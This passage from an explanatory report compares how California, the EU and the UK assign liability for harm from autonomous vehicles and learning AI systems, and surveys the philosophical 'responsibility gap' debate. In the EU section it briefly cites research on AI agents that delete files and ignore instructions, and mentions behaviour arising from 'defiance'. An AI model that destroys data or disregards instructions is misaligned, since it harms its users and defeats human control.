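One verdict that is under appeal can't settle the matter, particularly since juries don't explain their reasons. But it suggests a sensible rule that a declared domain should protect a maker only as far as the maker did what it reasonably could to keep the system within it. If Tesla had locked Autopilot to highways and McGee had hacked the lock, the company would have had a much better case.

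### The European Union: defects and learning after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, which makes it easier for people to claim for harm from AI systems. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim. The damage can include the loss of personal data, so losing a private inbox might qualify, but losing a company's project files would not.

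A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Three of the factors courts consider are directly relevant to learned systems.

The test for foreseeable use is how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, whatever the maker intended. Two points in the directive's preamble would have counted against Tesla. Foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

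Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A claimant doesn't have to show whether the behaviour was a mistake, a wrongly learned aim or defiance.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This provision covers changes like Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars began driving past school buses.

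The directive also divides losses differently, because a third party's share of the fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In the Florida verdict, Tesla bore a third of the fault, so it owes a third of the compensatory damages. If Autopilot had been defective under EU law, Benavides' family could have claimed their full loss from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts award much smaller sums, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

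Manufacturers still have one defence that resembles an appeal to unpredictability, which is to prove that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer that didn't look can't use the defence. After several years of published research on agents that delete files and ignore instructions, a developer would have trouble proving that such a defect was impossible to discover.

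### The United Kingdom: deciding in advance who answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car is on the road. Every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the carmaker or the software developer. That company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

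The "user-in-charge", the person in a position to take control while the car drives itself, commits no offence through the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company, which can face fines or lose its authorisation. The car can issue a demand for the user to take over, for example when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle. It must give them enough time, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. Vehicles that drive with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator.

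Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim when a car that is driving itself causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to wait for engineers to establish whether a sensor failed, a rule was missing or someone wrote the priorities in the wrong order.

McGee would have had no immunity under this scheme, because Autopilot needed a driver to watch the road. The Act addresses the misunderstanding behind such crashes by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself.

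The three systems handle the failures that engineers distinguish roughly as follows:

| Kind of failure | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain use | the maker may argue that the use was unforeseeable or the user's fault | the maker answers for foreseeable use, including some misuse, if the product was defective | the company answers for a safe handover, and the user for driving once the handover period ends |
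| Specification gap | the plaintiff must show carelessness or a defective design | the omission is no excuse if people were entitled to expect the missing safety | the safety standard is a careful and competent driver, so a gap is no excuse |
| Requirement breach | strong evidence of fault or a defect | courts presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm | the regulator can penalise the company, and the insurer pays the victim |
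| The system "acted on its own" | AB 316 bars this defence | the maker stays liable for unexpected behaviour it made possible | no effect on who answers |

The last row would read the same whether or not the system had understood the rule it broke.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the main argument against holding people responsible for what learning machines do. He assumed that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had some control over what happened. The maker of a conventional machine knows how it will behave and is responsible for its faults, while an operator who ignores the manual is responsible for the misuse. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience and stores what it has learned in a form that people can't readily inspect. Neither the maker nor the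 operator can then predict or fully control it, so it's unfair to blame either of them, and the machine itself can't be blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

The California Assembly's privacy committee expected AI tools to take some actions that were neither what the owner wanted nor "traceable to a human design choice".

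The simplest reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who releases a system knowing that it will sometimes behave unpredictably had full control over whether to release it. The EU preamble reflects this view. This reply works well for the incidents in Tempe, Austin and San Francisco, where people had chosen the braking rules, ranked the priorities and set the number of remote staff. It works less well for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

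Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology, argued in 2015 that such a gap isn't inevitable, because whether anyone is responsible for a machine depends on the arrangements people make. They can refuse to deploy one until somebody has accepted responsibility for it. Britain's authorised self-driving entity is close to a legal version of this arrangement.

Other replies separate blame from payment. A manufacturer under strict liability, or a British insurer, pays without anyone having to show that it deserves blame. This compensates the victim, but the legal philosopher John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people also want someone to punish. He warned that they may pick a scapegoat when a robot does harm and no human deserves the punishment. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) add that victims and the public may also want an explanation, and that officials and engineers need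 to know in advance what they are responsible for, neither of which an insurer's payment provides.

AB 316 closes less of the gap than its supporters suggest. It stops a defendant from blaming the machine, but a plaintiff who sues for negligence and can't show that any human was careless still loses. In Matthias's hardest case, where an agent does something harmful that no reasonable developer or user would have foreseen, the statute would change nothing and the victim would bear the loss. Strict liability would help that victim, but with the consequences TechNet feared. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want to impose civil and even criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models, though for misuse of those models.

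Delaware is considering almost the opposite approach. In July 2026, its officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that AI systems run autonomously (Claims Journal (2026)). Victims could sue the firm even if no human was at fault, but they would recover little if it had few assets and its founders could not be made to pay. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whose article the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in support of AB 316, warned that legal personhood for AI could let the people and companies that profited from it avoid liability for the harm it does.
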